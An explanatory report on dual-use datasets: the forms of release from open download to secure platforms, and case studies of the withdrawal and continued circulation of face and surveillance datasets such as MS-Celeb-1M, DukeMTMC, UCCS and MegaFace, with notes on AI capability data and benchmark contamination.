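# How dual-use datasets have been released, restricted and withdrawn, and what this means for AI capability data

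## What dual-use datasets are and how they are released

A dual-use dataset serves legitimate research but can also help someone cause harm. Examples include face photographs, surveillance video, medical and genetic records, malware samples and measurements of dangerous viruses. The people who assemble these datasets usually have ordinary aims, such as testing an algorithm or finding the genes behind a disease. They have to decide who else may have the data and on what terms, often years before anyone can tell what it will be useful for.

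The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Biologists have probably argued about it the most. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) applies it to any knowledge, information, method, product or technology from peaceful research that someone might use for harm. That covers a great deal of science, so WHO uses a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern", for work that someone could easily misapply with little or no modification.

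There is no agreed list of which datasets count as dual-use. According to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, journal publishers and editors who met in September 2025 discussed differing definitions as one of their difficulties and wanted better management of sensitive data and code. The United States has since moved away from the term "dual use research of concern". According to ASPR (2026), the federal office for health emergencies, the 2024 policy on such research was replaced in July 2026 by the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The new categories depend on what an experiment does to a biological agent, such as making it spread more easily, and on which country the work happens in. Purely computational research is not prohibited unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy mainly covers experiments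 and is much looser on information, where research institutions are to avoid releasing anything that compromises national security.

### Three routes to harm

Dual-use datasets can most directly harm the people they describe. For example, someone could work out which volunteer in a genetic study a particular genome belongs to, and learn of a condition that the volunteer had told nobody about. They may not even need the original file. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked researchers for advice on sharing generative AI tools, it warned that these tools can memorise records from their training data and later leak them.

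Datasets can also cause harm through the systems people build from them, and that harm usually falls on people who are not in the data. In 2007, researchers released Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of photographs for measuring progress in face recognition. During the COVID-19 pandemic, another team added face masks to the pictures so that software could learn to recognise people with covered faces. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) reports critics' objection that some people cover their faces to avoid recognition. That objection applies even if no one in the original photographs is harmed.

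The last route to harm is the knowledge a dataset contains. A table showing which mutations help a virus escape antibodies is useful both to a vaccine designer and to someone who wants a worse virus, and either can use it just by reading it. Removing names doesn't reduce this risk, because the table contains none. The same table can also be used to train a model, so one dataset may do harm by more than one route.

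WHO calls something that could cause harm a hazard, and speaks of a risk only once somebody has considered how likely and how severe the harm would be. For datasets, the useful measure is marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible with other available sources. This can differ from how alarming the contents look. A file of well-known facts may add almost no risk, or a lot if finding and cleaning the facts was the hard part. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes this point about biology, where rules matter little once the knowledge has spread widely. It describes a proposal from more than 100 researchers to protect only a narrow band of data that materially increases the potential for misuse.

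### Capability data and evaluation sets

Capability data are data that make an AI system more capable in a domain where misuse would be serious, whether they are used to train the system or supplied to it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) brings together the best evidence that particular data have this effect, which comes from biology. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, tried leaving viral proteins out of its training data, and the model did noticeably worse on virus-related tests. The developers of Evo 2, which learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Evo 2 then did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans.

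Some of the same researchers then fine-tuned Evo 2, training the finished model a little further, on sequences from human-infecting viruses, which had been left out of its original training data. It got better at predicting other such sequences that it had not seen, and better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. The data clearly contributed something, and a developer's decision to leave them out works only as long as nobody else can get both the model and the data.

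A dataset's content may not show which abilities a model will gain from it. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models mostly gain abilities close to the content of their training data, but they concede that some models predict viral fitness from genetic sequence alone, without the laboratory measurements one might expect them to need. They present their classification of pathogen data as hypotheses to test.

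The definition includes data "supplied to" a system because a system can use data it never trained on, such as records a user pastes into a prompt. NIH already treats this as a form of sharing. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) told researchers that entering restricted genomic data into a public AI tool breaks their agreement not to pass the data on.

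An evaluation set is a collection of questions or tasks, usually with answers, used to measure what an AI system can do. It differs from capability data in how people use it, since a question with its correct answer can also serve as a training example. Peng and colleagues observe that machine learning datasets are often used both as a benchmark for one task and as raw material for others.

Training a model on a test dataset can cause two problems. The first is contamination, where test questions or answers enter the training data and the model's score no longer measures its ability. The second arises only when the questions deal with a dangerous skill, since training on them may pass on some of that skill. Leaked expert questions about handling viruses might cause both problems, whereas leaked school arithmetic problems would cause only the first. Researchers have to measure how much a few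 hundred questions can add to the skill of a model already trained on much of the internet.

One easy defence against contamination is a canary string, a unique piece of text placed in a file. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop any document that contains it. Outsiders can test whether the file was used by prompting the finished model with the start of the string. If the model completes it, the file was almost certainly in the training data. The defence depends on developers running the search, and it fails for any copy from which someone has removed the string.

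### From open download to no release

Creators have options besides publishing a dataset or withholding it. The table lists the forms of release from most to least open.

| Form of release | What the user has to do | What the creator can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Nothing | The original download page, but no copy |
| Licence | Accept written terms | A legal claim against rule-breakers, if the creator finds them |
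| Request form | Give a name, an affiliation and a purpose | Future downloads, and a list of who received the data |
| Controlled access with download | Pass a review and sign terms | Renewal of access, and a contract that can require deletion |
| Secure platform | Pass a review, then analyse the data where they sit | The data, the log of what users did, and every file that leaves |
| Hidden test set | Submit a system for testing | The questions and answers; the user sees scores |
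| No release | Rely on the published findings | Everything, short of theft or a leak |

Users can accept a dataset's licence with a click, but the creator rarely learns who ignored it. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, allows only non-commercial research and education. Peng and colleagues nonetheless found nine public code repositories offering models trained on ImageNet under commercial licences, and widely used programming tools included such models. One forum user explained that people assume data licences do not apply to the models "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". The researchers call this part of their evidence tentative and anecdotal, since it rests partly on 14 discussion threads.

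A request form at least gives a dataset's owner a list of the people who asked for access. On Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, owners can approve requests automatically or one at a time, download a report of who has access, and reject any user later, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Rejecting a user blocks further access but doesn't delete files the user has already saved.

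Controlled access means that data go only to approved applicants who have signed terms. Many request forms resemble controlled access, and NIH's (2025) draft policy for data on human participants gives usable criteria for telling them apart. A repository would have to review each request before granting access, authenticate the requester's identity, restrict sharing with certain countries and meet a recognised security standard. Registration alone or non-binding advice on how to use the data would not count. The draft covers genomes, biometric identifiers and images of the face or head, among other types. The public had until 18 March 2026 to respond (NIH, *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information*, 2026).

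Under controlled access, approved users receive a copy of the data. A secure platform is a computing environment where approved users can analyse data but may not take it away. Researchers submit their code, the platform runs it, and every file leaving the platform goes through an output check, an inspection meant to stop the underlying records from leaving with the results. Health researchers in England and Wales already work this way on platforms such as OpenSAFELY and the SAIL Databank. Many secure platforms organise their rules under five headings, the "Five Safes": safe people, projects, data, settings and outputs.

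The output check in this arrangement is harder to do for AI models. An inspector can read through a table of averages, but a trained model is a file of perhaps billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the model has memorised a patient's record or learned how to improve a virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid users to take out the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous biological data. They also point out that existing platforms have succeeded in work other than large AI training runs, which need far more computing power than most platforms have.

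A hidden test set is test data that the evaluator keeps private, releasing only the scores of the systems tested on it. This works well for evaluation, because developers can get a score without seeing the questions, but poorly for geneticists, who need to explore the data themselves. The protection is strongest when the evaluator runs the system on its own machines, because otherwise it has to send the questions to the developer's servers.

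Creators can mix these forms within one dataset. *AuditRepairBench* (2026), a benchmark built from records of AI agents at work, releases a "Lite" subset openly and offers controlled access to the full records to people who need them.

### What a creator can do after release

Withdrawal means the creator stops distributing a dataset that was already released. This can work by making the data hard to find or by telling other researchers to stop using them. Files that go on circulating from other sources, which Peng and colleagues call "runaway data", weaken both effects. This happened with MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs. If the creator takes down the page without giving a reason, the takedown also does much less to discourage use, because researchers can't tell whether the creator had a moral objection or the web address lapsed.

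Maintainers can remove a dataset's worst contents and reissue it, which keeps the rest available. After researchers showed in 2019 that many pictures of people in ImageNet were labelled with slurs, its maintainers removed the images in those categories. Older copies stay unchanged unless their holders replace them.

Getting copies deleted requires more of the creator, who has to know who has the data and have some way to make them delete it. A contract signed under controlled access provides both, while an open download provides neither.

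Deleting trained models goes furthest, and whether a dataset's creator can demand it depends on how far the dataset's rules cover derivatives, meaning datasets or trained models made from it. When users asked whether ImageNet's terms apply to models trained on it, a representative of Keras, a programming tool that includes such models, replied that a model generally has its own licence and doesn't inherit the dataset's. NIH, by contrast, treats a generative model trained on its restricted genomic data as a derivative. Researchers may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and may not keep it after the project closes. NIH says these rules are interim until it issues further guidance.

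### Four questions to ask of any release

Could the creator recall the copies? The answer depends on the form of release and on how many derivatives exist, including models.

Dataset creators differ in whom they screen and what they screen for. An identity check confirms that applicants are who they claim to be but reveals little about what they intend to do. A review of the proposed project reveals somewhat more. Screening can also apply only to certain institutions, as with the many US research rules that bind only those with government funding.

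Often nobody was in a position to notice when a dataset was misused. Peng and colleagues examined how 38 datasets were managed and found that none had a stable identifier that others could use to trace its use. To learn how three face and person datasets and their derivatives had been used, they went through nearly 1,000 papers, which mostly showed uses in published research. Bloomfield and colleagues list better tools for detecting misuse: logs of who opened what, alarms for unusual downloads, hidden marks that identify a leaked copy, and decoy records that no honest project should touch. Several of these are still immature, especially hidden marks. If a dataset's creator had no such tools, the absence of reported misuse is weak evidence that none took place.

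Some of the research losses from restricting and withdrawing datasets are easy to document. NIH's data-access committees can take months to review a request, and applicants have found it difficult or impossible to appeal. When a face recognition dataset is withdrawn, critics who want to study what a system learned from can no longer inspect the pictures. It is much harder to count the studies that nobody attempted because the application looked too long or the platform too expensive.

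## MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC: withdrawn in 2019 and still used

In the spring of 2019 Microsoft and Duke University each took down a dataset that researchers around the world were using to build systems that recognise or track people. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M held ten million photographs of faces gathered from the web, and Duke's DukeMTMC was video of people walking across its campus. Anyone could download either dataset, so neither institution could get the copies back. Peng and colleagues at Princeton later counted how often people used the data after the withdrawals, so there are figures on the effect of withdrawal in these two cases.

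### Ten million faces and a million names

Five Microsoft researchers built MS-Celeb-1M because academics had far less data than companies did. *MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the largest public face dataset at the time had about 500,000 pictures of 10,000 people. Google had a private dataset of 100 to 200 million pictures of 8 million people.

The team started with Freebase, a public database of facts, and kept the entries for real people whose faces were known. They ranked these people by how often web pages mentioned them and took the top million. They published about ten million pictures of the 100,000 most mentioned people. For the other 900,000 or so, they published only names and database keys, and encouraged researchers to bring in outside data.

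The Microsoft researchers who built MS-Celeb-1M called all one million people on their list celebrities, though by their own count more than 90% of them were each mentioned in fewer than 30 web documents. In *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021), the researcher Adam Harvey, who went through the biographies of the people whose pictures Microsoft had released, reports 798 journalists among them, with more than 69,000 pictures. There were 220 pictures of the artist Ai Weiwei and 107 of the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Nobody had asked these people for consent. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2019 (reprinted in The Irish Times as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*) that Microsoft had relied on Creative Commons licences allowing academic reuse of the photographs. The copyright holder grants such a licence, and is often not the person in the picture.

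The newspaper also named Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote a well-known book on surveillance, and Julie Brill, a former US consumer-protection commissioner, as people in the dataset. Harvey's table shows that Microsoft distributed their names but no photographs of them. This gave them limited protection, because others could use the names to find photographs. Researchers at a laboratory run jointly by SenseTime, a Chinese face recognition company, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong searched the web for names on the list and added about 7 million pictures of another 285,000 people to their own collection, which Microsoft's withdrawal of its photographs could not affect.

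### Eight cameras at Duke

DukeMTMC came from the laboratory of Carlo Tomasi, a computer scientist at Duke. In March 2014 his team set up eight cameras around campus and recorded 85 minutes of video from each, when students would be moving between classes. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) reports more than 2 million frames of around 2,000 students. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation paid for the work.

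The team released the data in 2016 to help researchers follow many people at once as they leave one camera's view and enter another's, a task called multi-target, multi-camera (MTMC) tracking. The video came with hand-made labels showing who was where. *Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking by Hierarchical Clustering* (2017), a paper that Harvey attributes to the Chinese company Megvii, counts more than 7,000 separate tracks of people in the video and calls that number very large compared to similar datasets.

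Duke's Institutional Review Board, the committee that approves research on human subjects, had allowed only filming in a "defined indoor space" and a dataset that other researchers could get on request. The team filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. They put up posters at the entrances to the area, with contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased, and nobody got in touch. It isn't clear how many passers-by read the posters.

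Filming outdoors captured people the board hadn't considered, but publishing the data openly probably did more to make the later problems hard to fix. Under the approved plan, Duke would have had a list of everyone who received the video. After the data had spread, university spokesman Michael Schoenfeld told the student newspaper, "We have no way of knowing how it was used."

### Who was using the data

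Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace traced some of the datasets' users through a project called MegaPixels, later renamed Exposing.ai. They collected research papers that cited each dataset, checked whether the authors had used it, and mapped the authors' institutions. For DukeMTMC they verified 143 citations from China, 47.8% of the world total, and 57 from the United States. The users included two Chinese military academies and the companies SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and CloudWalk. The *New York Times* had named all four companies as suppliers of face recognition to Chinese police, at a time when the authorities were using such systems to track the Uyghur minority.

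The American users included Microsoft and the Department of Homeland Security. Harvey remarks in *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) that the companies in China technically had the same reasons for using the data as anyone else, and that all of this research matched what the dataset was released for. Tomasi disagreed about the purpose, writing that the laboratory had never worked on face recognition and wanted only to analyse how objects move in video, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other". Both can be right, because software that follows a person from camera to camera is useful for surveillance whatever its inventors intended, and other researchers soon adapted the video for tasks that Tomasi's team had not worked on.

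Harvey found a similar mix of users for MS-Celeb-1M. IBM, Nvidia, Panasonic, Alibaba and Hitachi had all used it, although the licence allowed only non-commercial research. In one paper, SenseTime used it to develop software that infers a person's race, the size of their nose and whether their eyes are narrow. Researchers affiliated with Microsoft in Asia had also used the photographs in a project with China's National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the country's Central Military Commission.

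This evidence concerns the use of the datasets in published research. The evidence that they were used in deployed surveillance systems is weaker. Harvey notes, for example, that Huawei used MS-Celeb-1M and was later building a system to track foreign journalists in China, but his page does not show that the dataset was used in that system. Peng and colleagues looked for commercial use of DukeMTMC and found no clear evidence of any.

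The marginal risk is also hard to judge. MS-Celeb-1M was meant to help people who had no large private collection of faces. A company that already supplied the police may have had plenty of its own pictures, and may have wanted the public data mostly to compare its results with other groups'. The harm to the people in the photographs and video is easier to establish, because it didn't depend on what any company built.

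### Two takedowns

Coverage in the *Financial Times* in April 2019, which drew on Harvey's findings, prompted Duke's review board to investigate. The university took the DukeMTMC website down on 25 April. Schoenfeld explained in an email to the student newspaper that the team had neither collected nor released the data in the way the board had approved.

In June, Tomasi published a letter, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), in the same newspaper and apologised to everyone the cameras had recorded. Tomasi named the two departures from the board's guidance, "recording outdoors rather than indoors, and making the data available without protections", and said that the board was not to blame.

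Microsoft removed its site that spring without an announcement, and Roberts (2019), in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*, described the dataset as having "quietly disappeared". The company told the *Financial Times* that the site had been for academic purposes, that the employee who ran it had left, and that it had retired the site "because the research challenge is over". Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, thought Microsoft had probably removed it because its lawyers were worried about Europe's data protection law, which had come into force the year before and sets strict conditions for using faces to identify people. Microsoft said it wasn't aware of any problem under that law.

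Peng and colleagues still treat Microsoft's removal as an ethical withdrawal, since it came within days of a critical report and people don't usually delete a dataset because a competition has ended. But the official explanation gave other researchers no reason to stop using the dataset, and Microsoft's own staff apparently saw none either. In November 2019, Microsoft researchers posted a paper on reading facial expressions that used a model trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and Harvey found that they had published a smaller version of the dataset with it.

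Duke's explanation was much franker, but it appeared on the letters page of a campus newspaper in North Carolina, where few of the people who needed it would have seen it. A student in another country who looked for DukeMTMC would have found an error message at the dataset's web address. Neither Duke nor Microsoft asked people who already had the data to stop using it. When Tiny Images, another image collection, was withdrawn, its creators asked people to stop using it and delete their copies.

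### Counting the uses

Peng and colleagues began with a list of 54 face and person datasets, each with at least 100 citations. MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were the most cited of those their creators had withdrawn. They added Labeled Faces in the Wild, which was still available, because it was the most influential of the older datasets.

People who use a derivative of a dataset often don't cite the original, so the researchers looked for papers citing either one. They first used Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, to collect every paper citing the three original datasets. They then searched the text of those papers for mentions of derivatives and collected the papers citing any derivative with at least 100 citations. By December 2020 they had collected 1,404 papers for MS-Celeb-1M, 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 7,732 for Labeled Faces in the Wild.

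There were too many papers to read, so for each dataset they sampled 20% of the papers or 400, whichever was smaller, spread across the years of publication. Some papers were in more than one sample, which left 946 different ones. Peng read these and recorded whether each paper only cited the dataset or used it, and which version it used.

The researchers found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020, after both datasets had been withdrawn. The table breaks down these uses and shows what the researchers could still find online.

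| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers sampled | 276 | 275 |
| Uses in 2020 papers | 54 | 73 |
| Uses of the original | 11 | 1 |
| Uses of a derived dataset | 17 | 72 |
| Uses of a trained model | 26 | 0 |
| Original still online | Yes, on third-party sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still offering the images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering trained models | 20 | None found |

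Since the sample was a fifth of the papers, the full collection should contain roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC from 2020 alone. The true totals are almost certainly higher. Semantic Scholar doesn't index every paper, and it had not yet added some from late 2020. When the researchers repeated the search in August 2021, they found 2020 papers on both datasets that their first collection had missed. They also kept finding derivatives that were not on their list, and knew of no systematic way to find them all. The figures also leave out any company that trained a product on the photographs without writing about it.

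As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, a paper published in 2020 may report experiments from before April 2019, or may have been under review when the dataset disappeared. Some of the 127 uses therefore come from people who had no chance to react, and the study can't show how many. It also can't show how much the datasets would have been used if Microsoft and Duke had not withdrawn them, so it doesn't establish that withdrawal had no effect.

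The detailed figures suggest that the withdrawal did have some effect. Across all years, the researchers documented 14 uses of the original Duke video, only one of which was in a 2020 paper. They documented 142 uses of DukeMTMC-ReID, a derived dataset that anyone could still download, and 63 of those were in 2020 papers. These figures are consistent with people mostly giving up the original video once they could no longer get it and continuing to use the derived dataset. But the numbers are small, and people may have been moving to the derived dataset anyway.

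In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, which reports an earlier stage of the same research, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found at least 135 papers that used the Duke data and were published after the takedown. Some of them passed peer review at CVPR and AAAI, two of the most prestigious conferences in the field.

### How the data stayed in circulation

The simplest way a withdrawn dataset stays in use is that people who have a copy post it again. MS-Celeb-1M reappeared in June 2019 on Academic Torrents, a site where people who download a file also share pieces of it with others, so no single server holds it. Harvey found that by 10 June people had downloaded it 44 times and copies were being shared from at least nine countries. Most of the sharing came from a Chinese AI company that said it was serving teachers and students. Microsoft's licence forbade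 redistribution, but it had been posted on the dataset's website and disappeared when the site did. Harvey told the *Financial Times* that people were also sharing the files on GitHub, Dropbox and Baidu Cloud.

The Duke data stayed in use mainly through derived datasets. Researchers made one of these, DukeMTMC-ReID, by cropping still pictures of people from the original video, using the boxes already marked in its labels. As far as Peng and colleagues could tell, this can be fully automated. DukeMTMC-ReID suits a slightly different task called person re-identification, in which software decides whether pictures from two cameras show the same person. It became far more popular than the original video and is much easier to share. Academic Torrents' *Duke MTMC Dataset* lists it as a 162-megabyte file, with the licence field blank.

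People then made further datasets from the derived ones. Harvey traced some of the Duke students through DukeMTMC-ReID into QMUL-SurvFace, a face recognition dataset partly funded by a company that sells video analysis to police forces. Another is Occluded-DukeMTMC. Its makers took the pictures down, but their script for producing them from DukeMTMC-ReID stayed online, so anyone could recreate the dataset in full.

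Most derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M were cleaned-up versions. The original had many pictures filed under the wrong name, and several teams removed the errors, which made their versions better for training than Microsoft's. A competition at a leading conference in October 2019, some months after the withdrawal, used one team's cropped faces. The organisers offered the pictures as a 25-gigabyte download, and Huawei put up a $5,000 prize.

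Nearly half of the uses of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020 were of models that someone else had trained on its photographs. A researcher who downloads one of these models gets most of the benefit of the ten million photographs without having them, and may not know which dataset the model was trained on. Few of the repositories offering these models repeated Microsoft's ban on commercial use.

Finally, people kept looking for the data because nobody had clearly told them not to. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts from people asking where to get one of the two datasets. Two of the posts mentioned the privacy investigations or linked to news of them, and asked anyway. One student, writing a thesis on person re-identification, complained that every paper on the subject used the Duke data and that the work was stuck without it. Researchers in this field compare methods by testing them on the same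 pictures, so a student without the standard dataset can't make that comparison. The withdrawal did hinder some people, including people who had done nothing wrong.

### Brainwash and the Colorado photographs

Stanford withdrew a smaller dataset in the same months. Its researchers had wanted to train software to pick out people in crowded scenes, so they saved footage from a webcam that streamed live from Brainwash, a San Francisco café. Stanford told the *Financial Times* that it had removed the dataset at the request of one of the study's authors. According to The Stanford Daily's *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions* (2020), clips of the café's customers were still on YouTube more than a year later.

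UnConstrained College Students, a face dataset from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, is the only one of the four datasets to become available again. In 2012 and 2013, a team there photographed students from about 150 metres away, using a camera with an 800-millimetre lens pointed out of an office window. The team intentionally did this without the students' knowledge, because people under surveillance don't pose. American defence and intelligence agencies funded the research. *UCCS* (Harvey, 2021) showed that the files still contained the date and time of each photograph. The team itself had pointed out that a student with a class every Monday and Wednesday would appear on camera almost every Monday and Wednesday. The files therefore recorded some people's routines as well as their faces.

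The university suspended the dataset by 15 April 2019. Terrance Boult, the professor in charge, thought much of the criticism came from a misunderstanding. Biometric Update's *UCCS facial recognition dataset creator says research succeeded and privacy concerns misplaced* reports his claims that the photographs had never been open to the public, that researchers needed a restricted licence to get them, and that the team had held them back for five years. The photographs contained no names, and an ethics board had reviewed the project. These are real differences from Duke, where the team departed from what its board had approved. But they don't address the complaint that none of the students had agreed to take part, and Harvey found no way for a student to get out of the dataset.

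For a while, the photographs seemed likely to stay offline. In June 2020 a Spanish researcher asked a mailing list for low-resolution pictures of faces. Boult replied, in *Low And Very Low Resolution Face Image Datasets* (2020), that there was no money for a revised version and that nobody knew if one would appear. Boult also suggested alternatives, including QMUL-SurvFace, the dataset in which Harvey had found the students from Duke.

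The revised version came out in March 2024 as part of the *UCCS Watchlist Challenge*, a competition run by the University of Zurich. Companies and universities could apply. The organisers asked applicants to accept a licence and email a link to a web page showing that they had some seniority in the field, then sent those they approved a download link and a password. Kasım, Boult and colleagues (2024) say in *Watchlist Challenge* that they also re-encoded the pictures to remove metadata showing when and how the team took them, in response to Harvey's criticism.

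So the photographs returned under a form of controlled access, without the timestamps that had revealed students' routines. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a team changing its practice because of the criticism. The new rules still have the usual gaps of controlled access that allows downloads, and they do not address the students' lack of consent.

The organisers of the same competition gave entrants a standard face recognition model to measure their systems against. It had been trained on MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft had withdrawn five years earlier. One team built its system on another version. Both training sets appear in the paper as routine technical details. One competition can't show how common such use was by 2024, and the Princeton count stops in 2020, which is also too early to show whether conference rules made a difference. In 2021,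 Peng and colleagues noted that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, already had ethics guidelines covering the use of datasets, and urged conference organisers to go further and require authors to check whether a dataset had been withdrawn.

### The case against making datasets disappear

Some critics of these datasets don't want them to disappear. Peng and colleagues quote an objection from the scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, who was himself on Microsoft's list of a million names. Crawford and Paglen's essay *Excavating AI* first drew wide attention to the slurs in ImageNet's labels. They argue that if a dataset has shaped systems people meet in everyday life, researchers need to be able to study it, and someone should work out how to allow that without adding to the harm.

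Harvey's own work supports them. Harvey could count the journalists in MS-Celeb-1M, and discover that the Colorado files revealed students' movements, only because the data were available to inspect. If Microsoft and Colorado had kept the data private from the start, the people in the pictures would have been safer, but nobody outside would have known that the collections existed or what was in them.

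Bias research also depends on access to such data. Researchers used MS-Celeb-1M to build Racial Faces in the Wild, a test of whether face recognition works equally well for different groups, which includes 3,000 people in each of four racial categories. To sort the faces, they uploaded them to a service owned by Megvii, one of the companies supplying surveillance technology in Xinjiang. The test may well have helped to make some systems fairer, but the project also shows why people wanted the data gone. The researchers put racial labels on thousands of people who had never agreed to be in the original dataset, and sent their pictures to a surveillance company.

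The objection applies strongly to the way Microsoft and Duke withdrew their data, because it burdened the wrong people. Anyone willing to ignore the withdrawal could still find MS-Celeb-1M within weeks. An auditor at a university who felt bound by the withdrawal could not properly use those copies and had no official place to apply for access.

It is a weaker argument for leaving the photographs on an open website, since auditors are few and could work under controlled access or on a secure platform. Microsoft could have removed the photographs and still given the public most of what it needed by leaving up the licence, a description of how the team had chosen people, and an honest reason for the withdrawal. Whether to publish the list of names is a harder question, because people have a right to know whether they are on it, but SenseTime's partners had shown that anyone can use such a list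 to collect more faces. A search page that checks one name at a time would let people find out without making the whole list public.

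## MegaFace and Diversity in Faces: licences, request forms and lawsuits

MegaFace and Diversity in Faces were large collections of ordinary people's faces from the photo-sharing website Flickr. The University of Washington released MegaFace in 2015, and IBM released Diversity in Faces in early 2019. The photographers had set conditions on the use of their pictures, and anyone who wanted either dataset had to request it. Public records and court papers have since identified many of the requesters, so these cases show fairly well what licences and request forms can do.

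### Flickr's photographs and their conditions

Flickr lets its users attach a Creative Commons licence to a photograph, which allows anyone to copy it on certain conditions. Almost all of these licences require credit to the photographer, and some also forbid commercial use or altered versions. Harvey (2022), in *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem*, estimates that only about 2.3% of Flickr's photographs, or 468 million files, have such a licence. About 302 million of them have a licence that forbids commercial use.

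In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released a list of about 100 million Flickr photographs and videos with these licences. *YFCC100M* (2015) describes the download as a 12.5-gigabyte file of information about the pictures. The list's creators were also copying the pictures to cloud storage so that they would stay available for years. This helped researchers repeat experiments, but it meant users could no longer take a photograph out of circulation by deleting it from Flickr.

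Yahoo's list recorded each picture's licence, but its creators called the collection "free and legal to use", and Harvey thinks this led other researchers to ignore the licence conditions. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015) write in *The MegaFace Benchmark* that they wanted a public dataset "free of licensing restrictions". They write that Yahoo's collection met their requirements, but it did have licensing restrictions.

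The Washington team had a good scientific reason for wanting so many faces. The best systems scored above 95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, but that was only about as hard as finding one person among ten strangers. The team gave each system a photograph of a known person and asked it to find another picture of the same person among up to a million strangers from Flickr. Systems that had done well on the older test found the right person only 35% to 75% of the time. Companies and researchers then worked on the problem, and *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), the paper on IBM's dataset, reports later MegaFace results of 99.9%.

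The Washington researchers later expanded MegaFace. Harvey's *MegaFace* (2021) counts 3,311,471 photographs from 48,383 Flickr accounts in the larger version. Every photograph required some form of credit, but the dataset included none. It included the web address of each image file, but that address doesn't show who took the picture. Only 31% of the photographs had licences that allowed commercial use.

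Harvey says this would amount to 3,311,471 violations for each commercial use, if anyone enforced the licences. That claim is probably too confident. Creative Commons says its licence conditions apply to a dataset only where copyright law does, and its president at the time pointed out that fair use, an exception in US law, can allow copying without a licence. It is also unclear what counts as commercial, because Creative Commons's test is whether a use is primarily intended for commercial advantage, and a university competition that companies enter might or might not meet it.

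The university's failure to credit the photographers is clearer. It was distributing 855 gigabytes of their photographs, and Creative Commons says that a link to a page with the credits may sometimes be enough. Yahoo's list already contained the usernames, which the university could have used for such a page.

But crediting the photographers would have made MegaFace worse for many of the people in it, because a photographer's name next to a family picture is a strong clue to who is in the picture. Harvey calls this a catch-22, because a face dataset that follows the licence may break privacy law by linking names to biometric data. Creative Commons licences deal with the photographer's copyright and were never meant to protect the people photographed.

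### Who got the data

People who wanted MegaFace gave the university a group name, an affiliation and an email address. Kashmir Hill, a reporter at the *New York Times*, used a public-records request to get the list of applicants, which had thousands of entries. Applicants included the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman, the CIA's investment arm In-Q-Tel, Europol, the Turkish police and the Chinese camera maker Hikvision. Hoan Ton-That, a founder of Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police forces, also asked for the data. IBM's research centre did too, two years before IBM released Diversity in Faces.

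A request doesn't prove that someone used the data, but companies took part in MegaFace openly, and the university didn't try to exclude them. Google and the face recognition company NTechLab entered the first MegaFace competition, and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues published the companies' scores. The researchers also made an exception for Google, whose licensing conditions did not allow it to upload its system's output. The form was useful mainly as a record of who had requested the data, which Duke did not have for its campus video. That record became public only because a reporter obtained it under a public-records law.

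According to Harvey, the university stopped distributing MegaFace within days of the newspaper's story in October 2019, but didn't announce that the dataset was retired until about June 2020. Like the data that Microsoft and Duke withdrew, MegaFace had already given rise to other datasets. One of these, DiveFace, consists of race and gender labels for MegaFace pictures. The labels stayed online, though they are of little use without a copy of the pictures.

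IBM asked more of its applicants, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022). They emailed IBM a questionnaire confirming that they accepted the terms and would use the data only for research. The terms allowed only non-commercial research and forbade trying to identify the people in the pictures. Michele Merler, one of the dataset's creators, checked that each request had a "legitimate research purpose" and then sent a link to a temporary folder containing IBM's measurements of the faces and links to the photographs on Flickr.

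Two people working for Microsoft got the dataset this way in February 2019. Benjamin Skrainka, a contractor, was designing a way to compare face recognition products, including one that Microsoft was thinking of acquiring. Skrainka ran Microsoft's software on some of the pictures, decided that they looked too little like passport photographs, and stopped using them. Samira Samadi, a graduate student on an internship, was studying how people judge whether two faces are alike. Samadi applied with university credentials, looked at the pictures for about half an hour, and found that the dataset didn't include multiple pictures of the same person.

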